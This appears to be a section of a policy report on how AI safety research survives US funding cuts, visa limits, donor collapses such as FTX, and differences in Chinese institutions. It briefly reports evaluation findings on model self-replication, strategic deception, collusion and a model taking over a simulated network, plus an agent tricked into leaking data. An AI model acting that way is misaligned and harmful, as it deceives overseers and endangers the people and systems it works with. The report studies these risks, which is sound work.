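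A foreign researcher on an H-1B visa who loses a job in the United States generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave. AI companies can hire quickly and afford immigration lawyers, while a new safety post abroad may take much longer to arrange. After a withdrawal shock, the deadline would tend to push these researchers to accept the first offer from an American company, quite possibly to build products.

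American visa limits can also increase dispersal, because some researchers who would have moved to Berkeley now stay in London, Toronto or Bangalore. This helps the field if a local institute or laboratory hires them for safety work, since their jobs then don't depend on American visas. If they can find only ordinary software jobs, the talent is more spread out but less safety research gets done. Funders outside the United States can make the first outcome more likely by funding safety posts before the next group of students chooses where to go.

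## Research funding after the US federal cuts

The US government has disrupted its funding of university science since 2025, but it never paid for much AI safety research. The field's dependence on a few private donors is probably a bigger financial risk. The failure of one of these donors in 2022 hurt groups in several countries at once.

### Proposed cuts and enacted budgets

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a major federal funder of university research, including computer science. President Trump has twice proposed cutting its budget by more than half. Congress rejected the first proposal almost entirely.

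| Fiscal year | President's request | Provided by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10.18 billion (Biden) | $8.83 billion |
| 2026 | $3.90 billion (Trump) | $8.75 billion |
| 2027 | $3.96 billion (Trump) | A House subcommittee proposed $7 billion in April 2026 |

Most of these figures come from NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), and the subcommittee's figure comes from FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The 2027 request leaves out $900 million for an Antarctic research ship, which would not benefit computer scientists.

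Congress kept the National Science Foundation's 2025 funding at the previous year's level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. The agency still received $234 million less because the White House did not release some construction money.

The White House also proposed cutting NIST, the parent agency of the US centre, by $325 million in 2026. In January 2026, Congress largely preserved core research funding across the science agencies, but the administration proposed cuts again for 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* (2026). NIST's total budget is a poor guide to its safety work because the US centre gets only a small part of it.

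### Money that did not reach researchers

Even after Congress enacts a budget, an agency may not award the grants Congress intended. In the year to October 2026, NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

By mid-September 2026, NSF had awarded 6,200 grants that fiscal year, compared with 8,600 by the same time a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) also reports that the money NSF had committed fell from $8.1 billion to $6.3 billion in a year. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Nature report, says the number of new awards is likely to be the lowest since the early 1980s.

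One reason for the fall is temporary. NSF used to pay some grants in yearly instalments, but now mostly pays the full amount at the start. Suppose an agency has $300 million a year and starts 100 three-year grants annually, each costing $1 million a year. In the year it switches to paying in full, it still owes $300 million on older grants. If it pays this all at once, it has nothing left for new ones. Once the older grants are paid off, it can again afford 100 new grants a year. The effect at NSF was smaller because it paid only some grants in instalments.

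The other reason, which could last longer, is that NSF moved about $1 billion into a central account, mostly for a programme that covers advanced materials and AI. *TIP Was Sold as an Addition* (Widder, 2026) shows a similar shift between NSF's directorates. NSF's research account was the same size in 2026 as in 2024, but six older research directorates, including computing, lost $860 million between them, while the technology directorate grew by 46%.

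Some of that money may still go to AI researchers, but probably not to the same ones. NSF staff suspected that it was meant for X-Labs, a new scheme that pays each team $10 million to $50 million a year. The median NSF research grant in 2025 was about $154,000 a year. A professor with two doctoral students who study how to monitor AI systems could apply for a grant of that size, but not realistically for X-Labs funding.

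### Cancelled grants and the courts

By 29 August 2025, NSF had cancelled 1,552 grants with about $860 million unspent, and had possibly reinstated 417 others. Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* reports these figures from Grant Witness, which tracks federal research grants. In June 2026, Grant Witness's *NSF grant data update* gave a lower figure of $762 million. By then, Grant Witness had changed how it estimated the losses and NSF had begun another round of cancellations, so the drop of about $100 million does not measure funding returned to researchers.

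The cancellations hit subjects the administration dislikes, such as diversity and climate change. Most technical work on AI safety was probably spared, although a project on racial bias in AI models would have been at greater risk. The databases' totals don't separate AI safety from the rest of computer science, so they don't show how many safety grants NSF cancelled.

Researchers who work on a favoured subject have little protection if the government wants to punish their university. On 30 July 2025, NSF suspended tens of millions of dollars in grants to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with two form letters to its chancellor, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *Federal Judge Orders UCLA Research Grants Reinstated* (2025). The administration accused the university of antisemitism and of discriminating against women athletes, neither of which concerned the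 funded research.

UCLA's researchers were lucky that a court order was already in place when NSF suspended their grants. In June 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had blocked several agencies from cancelling University of California grants by form letter. Her order in *Thakur v. Trump* (2025) protects the university's lead researchers on grants from NSF and two other agencies. On 12 August, Lin ruled that the order also covered the UCLA suspensions, and NSF restored the grants immediately (Science, 2025).

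Researchers elsewhere had less protection. In a separate case, Judge Jia Cobb refused to pause the cancellation of about 1,600 grants worth more than $1 billion, according to E&E News' *Trump’s NSF wins early legal dispute over canceled grants*. Researchers with similar projects could therefore fare differently depending on whether they worked in California or Michigan.

NSF has continued to treat some universities differently from others. In May, Garisto (2026) reported in *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* that NSF was slowing grants to certain universities for unclear reasons. NSF also suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, according to a Feedbagel summary, *Court Allows NSF to Proceed with $1 Billion Research Grant Cancellations*. Berkeley is one of the main academic centres for AI safety, but it isn't clear whether any of the suspended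 grants were for AI.

### Federal grants for AI safety

The administration has declared AI a priority, but for NSF this has mostly meant a smaller proposed cut. The 2027 request would cut the agency's AI spending by 32%, from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million, compared with 55% for the whole agency. The computing directorate would lose 63% of its funding.

Safety has been a tiny part of this spending. NSF's main programme dedicated to safety was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which funded research on how to guarantee that machine-learning systems behave safely in unfamiliar conditions. NSF planned to spend $10 million a year on it in fiscal 2023 and 2024, which is about 1% of what the agency spent on AI in 2025.

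Private money funded part of the National Science Foundation's (NSF) Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, contributed $5 million, a quarter of the planned total. NSF announced first awards of $10.9 million. The programme's last deadline was in January 2024, a year before Trump returned to office, and the NSF page describing it (*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023) is now archived. The federal cuts therefore didn't end the programme, though a different administration might have renewed it.

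A new programme covers some of the same ground. In June 2026, NSF and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced AI Forge, in collaboration with the US centre. Its three subjects are central to AI safety:

- interpretability, which means making the behaviour and decisions of AI systems understandable to people
- control, which means keeping a model's behaviour within limits that people can verify
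- robustness against deliberate attack

Unlike the earlier programme, which expressly excluded research on defending AI systems against attackers, AI Forge is for national security. Military and intelligence agencies helped choose its 15 research challenges. NSF also wants to give university teams access to computing power and models from frontier companies, which few academics have. This access could be worth more to them than the grants, which Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, puts at $750,000 to $3 million per project.

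The language of the budget has moved in the same direction. NSF promised research on "explainability and robustness" in its 2026 budget chapter, *Artificial Intelligence*. In its 2027 request, it promises work on "interpretability, control and robustness". Adding "control" requires no spending, but it makes it easier for a researcher to argue that a safety project fits the agency's priorities.

The available records don't clearly show whether AI safety grants rose or fell. NSF's dedicated safety programme ended before the cuts, and a security programme with no published total budget has since taken up much of its subject. Ordinary grants, which safety researchers could also apply for, became scarcer. If Congress accepts the 2027 budget request, NSF expects the share of proposals that succeed to fall to 8%, from 19% in 2025.

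Both dedicated programmes have the same drawback for a geographic hedge, which is their focus on US institutions. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems accepted only institutions in the United States, and AI Forge is recruiting American universities. A safety group in Toronto was ineligible for the first, so it had no grant to lose, and it is probably ineligible for the second too.

### Continued spending on AI infrastructure

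NSF made fewer grants but kept starting projects to expand AI research and its computing power. In August 2026 it launched a $100 million programme for up to ten regional AI hubs, five times the planned budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) explains that NSF will mainly pay for coordination and training, while universities, states, donors and companies pool the computing resources.

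A month later, NSF announced an operations centre for the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time, data and models. *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the resource's pilot has supported more than 800 projects since 2024. In 2025, NSF, Capital One and Intel had announced $100 million for five AI institutes and a central hub. The institutes' subjects include mental health, new materials and drug development, but not the safety of advanced AI.

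Academic safety researchers can benefit from shared computing power, for example to study the inner workings of open-weight models, but they still need funding for students' stipends. The 2027 budget request would reduce the number of graduate students NSF supports from about 40,200 to 13,000.

### The FTX collapse

Because federal safety grants are so small, most independent safety groups depend on donors. The FTX Future Fund is the clearest example of the risk this creates. It was the charitable fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried ran from the Bahamas. The fund opened in February 2022 with AI safety as one of its main causes, and planned to give away at least $100 million that year.

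By the end of June 2022, the FTX Future Fund had committed about $132 million through 262 grants and investments, and by September the total was about $160 million. Only part of this was for AI safety; the fund also supported other subjects, such as pandemic prevention. On 10 November its staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

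The damage immediately affected organisations under different governments because they all relied on one company in the Bahamas. Two of the largest commitments, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, were to British organisations. Others were to groups in California.

Groups that had already received money from FTX were also at risk, because a bankruptcy estate can try to recover past payments for creditors. The FTX estate sought information about $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. The Alignment Research Center in Berkeley decided to return $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, a pair of linked British and American charities, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

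These organisations alone had received about $35 million, although some of it came from other parts of FTX. Nobody seems to have published a full account of how much of the $160 million the fund paid, or how much other donors replaced. At first the shock made other money harder to get. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its programmes on AI and other catastrophic risks because more groups would be competing for its grants, but it later invited affected groups to apply.

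A map of offices in 2022 would therefore have made the field look better protected than it was. In the worked example, five countries with equal, independent risks met the threshold with probability 0.993. If one donor pays for the work in all five and has a 10% chance of failing, the probability drops to 0.9 × 0.993, or about 0.89, which is almost as bad as a political shock that hits all five countries.

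A second donor helps less than one might expect. Suppose two independent donors, each with a 10% risk of failing, pay half of every group's budget. If one fails, all five groups lose half their capacity, and the threshold is met only if at least four countries avoid a political reversal. The overall probability of meeting the threshold rises to about 0.94. It would be higher if the remaining donor had enough money in reserve to quickly pay more.

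FTX failed because of fraud, but a government could cause a similar shock by changing foundations' tax status or restricting their grants abroad. A Canadian group that gets most of its money from California is exposed to American policy even if none of its staff has ever worked in the United States.

### Who pays now

No public database covers all spending on AI safety, so any measure of concentration is rough. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 80% of the combined total of its 2025 commitments and the yearly budgets of UK AISI and the US centre. American sources, including Coefficient Giving, account for about 82%.

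The effective number of funders is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares. This formula is closely related to the one for effective jurisdictions, but it allows for unequal shares. For these three sources the number is about 1.5, so they are only slightly more diversified than a single funder. Including smaller donors would raise it. One of the best known outside the United States is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype.

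Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. They have supported AI safety for about a decade and their wealth is real, so a sudden collapse like FTX's is unlikely. But a lawsuit or a crash in technology shares could force them to give less.

Newer donors could reduce this dependence on one couple, but funding would still depend on American technology. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and in October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation made an initial $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience". Only part of either sum will go to safety research. Both depend on the value of AI companies, so a crash in AI shares would hurt old and new donors at the same time. Researchers funded by such gifts may also hesitate to criticise the companies behind them.

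### Replacement money

The best-known new fund outside the United States is UK AISI's Alignment Project. Its grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. By February 2026 the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million (about $36 million). The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) reports that the first awards went to 60 projects in eight countries.

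The Alignment Project is nearly twice as large as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was, so it more than replaces that programme's funding for alignment research. But it is tiny compared with the $1.4 billion that NSF withheld, and it can't support the wider computer science departments where most safety researchers train.

The fund is managed in Britain but relies partly on American support. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and other supporters include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. If American companies withdrew under political pressure, the fund would shrink, although the British, Canadian and Australian governments could keep part of it going.

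The bigger weakness is that the money may not be repeated, and a university can't base a permanent post on a single round. In February 2026 the British government said a second round would open. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants.

The table compares this fund with other sources of money for safety research. None of them was clearly created to replace American grants.

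| Source | Size | Start | Open to researchers abroad? | Response to the US cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, from AI companies and donors | Over $10 million at launch | October 2023 | Yes | No, it came earlier |
| Safeguarded AI, from Britain's research agency ARIA | £59 million planned | 2024 | Yes | No, it came earlier |
| Canadian institute's research grants through CIFAR | C$2.4 million awarded in 2025 | Planned in April 2024 | Apparently mainly for researchers in Canada | No, it came earlier |
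| UK AISI Challenge Fund | £5 million | Early 2025 | Yes | No |
| EU contracts for technical help with AI safety | About €9 million | 2025 | Contracts, not research grants | No, they support the AI Act |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | July 2025 | Yes | No sign of it |

The Challenge Fund offered up to £200,000 per project, according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. My Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists it as open to research institutions and non-profits in any country. An American academic who had lost a federal grant could therefore have applied without moving.

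Grants open to researchers in any country are the fastest way to save a project, because the researcher keeps the same students, laboratory and visa. But a British grant to a Californian university doesn't build capacity in Britain, and if the American government later suspended that university's other funding, as it did at UCLA, the project might suffer anyway. Grants limited to institutions in the funder's own country are slower to help displaced researchers but better at creating a second centre of research. A funder that wants a hedge could use both, with short emergency grants for researchers anywhere and longer ones for posts outside the United States.

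### What grant data miss

Grant databases leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The companies don't publish comparable budgets, but the sums are probably large. A hundred researchers at $1 million each per year would cost $100 million a year, ten times the yearly budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, not counting computing power. Including this spending would make the field look better funded but more concentrated in American companies.

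Adding up grants can also count the same money twice. Open Philanthropy's $5 million is part of both its own giving and NSF's programme, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is part of both the company's spending and the British fund. The total may also include money that was never paid, as with some grants FTX promised, because a database may not distinguish promised grants from paid ones.

Cancelling a grant stops work almost at once, but the effects of awarding fewer new grants also take years to appear. NSF research grants last about three years on average, so many academics are still spending money awarded before 2025. Some projects funded by NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program could continue until 2028.

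Training new researchers takes even longer. In 1930s Germany, the dismissal of professors harmed students more than it harmed the colleagues who stayed, and the same could happen if professors can't afford new doctoral students. A student whom no professor can hire in 2026 would have finished a thesis around 2031, so publication counts may look healthy for several years after the next generation of researchers has been damaged.

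## Chinese AI safety bodies and Western political shocks

American grant cuts, visa fees and the fortunes of a few Californian donors hardly affect AI safety researchers in China. Their work would probably survive a change of policy in Washington or London better than work in any allied country, though it is less clear how much of that work the rest of the world could use.

### The association and its members

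Several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The association describes itself as China's version of a safety institute. Its members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research organisations under the industry ministry.

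CnAISDA is mostly a shared name for people who already had other jobs. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represented China in talks abroad and showed few signs of testing models itself. Its listed phone number and address are at Tsinghua. Its leaders say they have the government's support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, but the exact relationship is unclear. It has influential people, including Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

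Two similarly named bodies are not members. A Shanghai group started in July 2024 and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance that September, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* The Beijing institute shares researchers with an older laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In February 2026 the institute published a set of tests for frontier risks, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), and 17 of the paper's 21 authors list both affiliations. Adding up the staff of all these bodies would therefore count many researchers twice.

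Staff and budget figures are scarce, so published tests are the best guide to what each body can do:

| Body | What it is | Published tests |
|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Coalition of existing institutions | None of its own |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research laboratory; member of CnAISDA | Frontier-risk reports in July 2025 and February 2026 |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the industry ministry; member of CnAISDA | Assessments for which companies can register |
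| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Research institute, launched in 2024 | ForesightSafety Bench |
| Concordia AI | Independent social enterprise | Regular risk scores for frontier models |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Intergovernmental body, founded in July 2026 | None known |

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluation

The most detailed Chinese frontier-risk evaluation follows a framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI in 2025. The framework breaks each risk into the model's deployment environment, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make the harm possible. For example, a model that can write attack code is more dangerous if it has internet access and criminals can use it.

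Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) applied this method to recent frontier models. It set two thresholds for each risk, a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable danger. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone.

The evaluation covered seven risks, and no model crossed a red line in any of them:

- In hacking and in uncontrolled AI research (AI systems improving AI without human control), every model was in the green zone.
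- In self-replication and in strategic deception, most models were green, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were yellow.
- In persuasion and manipulation, most models were yellow.
- In biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were yellow.
- It also examined collusion between AI systems.

The finding on hacking is out of date, because less than a year later UK AISI watched Claude Mythos Preview take over a simulated company network. An updated evaluation, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), uses more complex hacking scenarios and tests whether one language model can persuade another. It also examines whether AI agents become less safe as they add to their own memory and tools, and it tests ways to reduce the risks. But it covers only five of the seven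 areas and leaves out biological and chemical risks.

Concordia AI's scores have also become more worrying. Its report for early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. An evaluator that only wanted to flatter Chinese industry would be unlikely to publish these results.

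CAICT and other members of CnAISDA test for both catastrophic risks, such as advice on making dangerous chemicals, and answers that the government thinks harm China's image. Singer and colleagues say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

### Company pledges and national standards

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that 17 companies then signed a domestic pledge.

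Chinese developers have published few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31, or 3.6%, had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Some of the 857 are probably minor variants or older models that nobody would expect to have a safety report, so the percentage makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. Companies may also test privately. DeepSeek reportedly evaluates its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results, so those evaluations are of little help to testers abroad.

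ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that Chinese rules don't require developers to regularly attack their own models to find weaknesses. Much of the government's work is on standards instead. Its main committee for AI security standards has proposed eight for AI agents, six of them for the next year or two. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* says the plans deal mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks, but also include limits on what agents may do on their own. In July 2026, the government was also building a safety benchmark for large models, with targets such as data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

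Loss of control is on China's official agenda but is not a high priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a large state-affiliated think tank ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

### Papers and money

Concordia AI also provides the best counts of Chinese safety papers. It counts technical papers on frontier AI safety, a much narrower category than ETO's. Topics include removing dangerous knowledge from a model, preventing the misuse of AI in biology, and testing models for power-seeking.

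Chinese researchers published nearly 15 AI safety papers a month in the six months before May 2024, and 11 key groups wrote a large share of them, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. By then there were 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

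The monthly number has almost quadrupled in about two years. This probably exaggerates the trend a little, because the first figure is an average and the other two are for single months, which might have been unusually busy. Concordia may also have changed its definition between reports. But these problems are unlikely to explain all of such a large rise, and the rise shows that the research doesn't depend on one laboratory.

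Independent researchers have gained much less. Nick Corvino, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026, said they had "basically no money", and few organisations offer full-time posts. Foreign donors can't easily help because Chinese law requires a foreign non-profit either to register an office in China or to run temporary projects through a Chinese partner, with the money passing through the partner's bank account. A collapse like FTX's would therefore do little harm to Chinese safety research, but donors abroad could do little to replace the Chinese government's support if the government withdrew it.

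### Whether China was responding to the West

Most of the institutions appeared too early to be a response to the Western changes of 2025. The Shanghai and Beijing bodies opened before Trump's election. CnAISDA held its Paris event on 11 February 2025 (Institute for AI International Governance, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event*, 2025), three days before Britain renamed its institute and almost four months before the United States renamed its own.

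If anything, China was copying the West's earlier enthusiasm for AI safety. A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about the subject since the late 2010s. Singer and colleagues describe how the 2023 summit in Britain and the first safety institutes helped well-connected experts make it respectable in Beijing. They think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a role in international discussions. If they are right, CnAISDA is a weaker hedge, because Beijing would have less reason to support it if other governments lost interest in safety.

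Domestic reasons unrelated to events in Washington became more important later. China wants more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, which will be difficult if people don't trust them. In March 2026 the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that attackers could trick OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security then published a guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", whose name drew more than a million views on one social network, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

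The World AI Cooperation Organization is more plausibly a response to American policy. China proposed it in July 2025, a month after the US renamed its AI Safety Institute, although Xi Jinping had already proposed a global AI governance initiative in 2023. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The organization's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

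So far the organisation is more useful as a forum for developing countries than as a source of safety capacity. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years. But these are for AI training in general, and a course on using AI in farming, for example, wouldn't teach someone to test a frontier model.

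### Chinese models as research material

Chinese open-weight models are probably more useful to foreign safety researchers than any Chinese institution. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *China* (2026), a briefing from the risk consultancy AKE, independent evaluators ranked it third among model families on several combined benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The British and American institutes found that its hacking results were further behind, so a high overall rank doesn't mean that a model has all the dangerous abilities of the leading models.

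Companies have their own commercial reasons to release such models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* suggests that open release attracts investors and staff, and that Chinese start-ups have too few chips to serve many users while training the next model. These reasons could disappear. A company with plenty of chips and paying customers might keep its best model to itself, as the leading American companies do.

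Open model weights help attackers as well as researchers. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published guidance on managing this risk in Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Some Americans see the models themselves as the danger. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and calls Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to national security. If Washington adopts that view, American researchers could lose permission to use the models even if Beijing still allows their release.

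### Export controls in Beijing and Washington

Chinese officials began private talks in June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the country's best models, including open ones, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). On 16 October the government published draft controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft controls cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not providing access over the internet to a model that runs on a company's own servers.

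Some of the proposed bans would hardly affect safety research, because they cover technology that foreign testers would not have received anyway. China would prohibit exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data and from agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

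China's draft export controls on cyber tools matter more. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) says the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. A strict official could apply such rules to a capable general model, or to test software that a Chinese laboratory wants to share with one in Singapore. Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model while the draft was pending, and Concordia's newsletter concluded that the controls were not the end of open weights. That seems right for now, but the draft suggests that China could impose a gatekeeping shock of its own.

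China's safety work also depends on Washington more than its institutions suggest. Chinese companies still rely on foreign chips in overseas data centres to train frontier models, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this overseas access as well as chip sales. If the restrictions work, the next Chinese open-weight models may be further behind the frontier. US policy can therefore make the models that Shanghai AI Laboratory studies less informative, even though a US election can't close the lab.

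### What "safety" includes

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials also use it for the security of the political system. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. He began with political security and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership and tighter control of online information.

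*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), an article from an American think tank on technology competition, argues that the main tension in Chinese AI policy is between control and speed, whereas Americans argue about safety and speed. It adds that developers in China usually worry more about politically sensitive answers than about future catastrophic risks, because a violation could ruin their business. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) calls parts of the state's approach "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

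This objection applies more to some work than to other work. A classifier that blocks criticism of the Party adds nothing to the world's safety capacity, even if its developer calls it a safety system, but a test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer measures the same thing in Shanghai as in London. Concordia's paper counts are therefore a better measure of useful work than official totals of "safety" standards or filings, which can include censorship.

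Control by one party is the larger risk. The Beijing and Shanghai laboratories have different staff, but the Chinese Communist Party could simultaneously order both to stop publishing, and no court or parliament would be likely to prevent it. China's 28 key research groups therefore count as one jurisdiction for political risk.

### What rivals can study together

The US and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements during the Cold War. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of AI safety research carry a low enough risk for similar cooperation. The Oxford-led project considered whether joint work would speed up dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm.

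Some safety methods fail the first of these checks. Training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful, so sharing improvements to this method could help a rival's industry. Tests for biological or nuclear risks can reveal weapons secrets. Jointly built software could contain a hidden backdoor.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification (checking that another country is keeping an agreement about AI) and protocols (shared procedures for safety work) may be particularly suitable areas for cooperation. These areas leave out much of what Chinese and Western evaluators do best. Shanghai AI Laboratory and UK AISI could agree on how to report a test for hacking ability much more safely than exchange the test itself.

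Official talks have moved slowly towards this kind of exchange. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year the two governments agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. They then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume them. In September they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

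*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, he praised a narrower agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. At the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Britain held its first AI dialogue with China in 2025.

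Experts on both sides want to keep the agenda small. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls and access to American models. They also want technical experts in both delegations, since the Geneva meeting stalled. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University similarly proposes exchanges on evaluation methods and parallel exercises for AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns that China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US".

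### Counting Chinese work in the world's safety capacity

The argument for including China is strongest where the results are public. A published method for detecting deception in a model is equally useful whoever invented it, and it stays available whatever happens in American politics. People all over the world also download Chinese models, and Chinese evaluators study them in more detail than most foreign institutes can.

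In the worked example of five countries, the chance of meeting the threshold was 0.90 because a common-cause shock could hit all five. Suppose China could meet the threshold alone and had an independent 20% risk of a reversal. The combined chance would rise to 0.98, since the work would fail only if both China and the other five failed. But if China kept its results secret, the chance for everyone else would stay at 0.90.

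It is also doubtful that Chinese AI safety bodies are independent of Western political shocks. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowing of frontier AI. Trump attacked efforts to constrain AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering". Each government fears falling behind the other, and this competition can link their policies even though they aren't allies, as the United States and Britain are.

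Chinese bodies are also limited in what they can test. They are not in the Network, and an American company is much less likely to give pre-release access to a laboratory in Shanghai than to one in London. If UK AISI closed, Chinese researchers could continue much of the published work on monitoring and deception, but not the pre-release tests.

It therefore makes sense to count China's papers, published tests and downloaded models as part of the shared pool of safety resources, but not its staff, private evaluations or coordinating bodies. Other countries can make the public part more dependable by repeating the tests. Where a Chinese laboratory publishes its test materials, an institute in Singapore or Ottawa can run the same test on the same open-weight model and compare the results without trusting the Chinese government.
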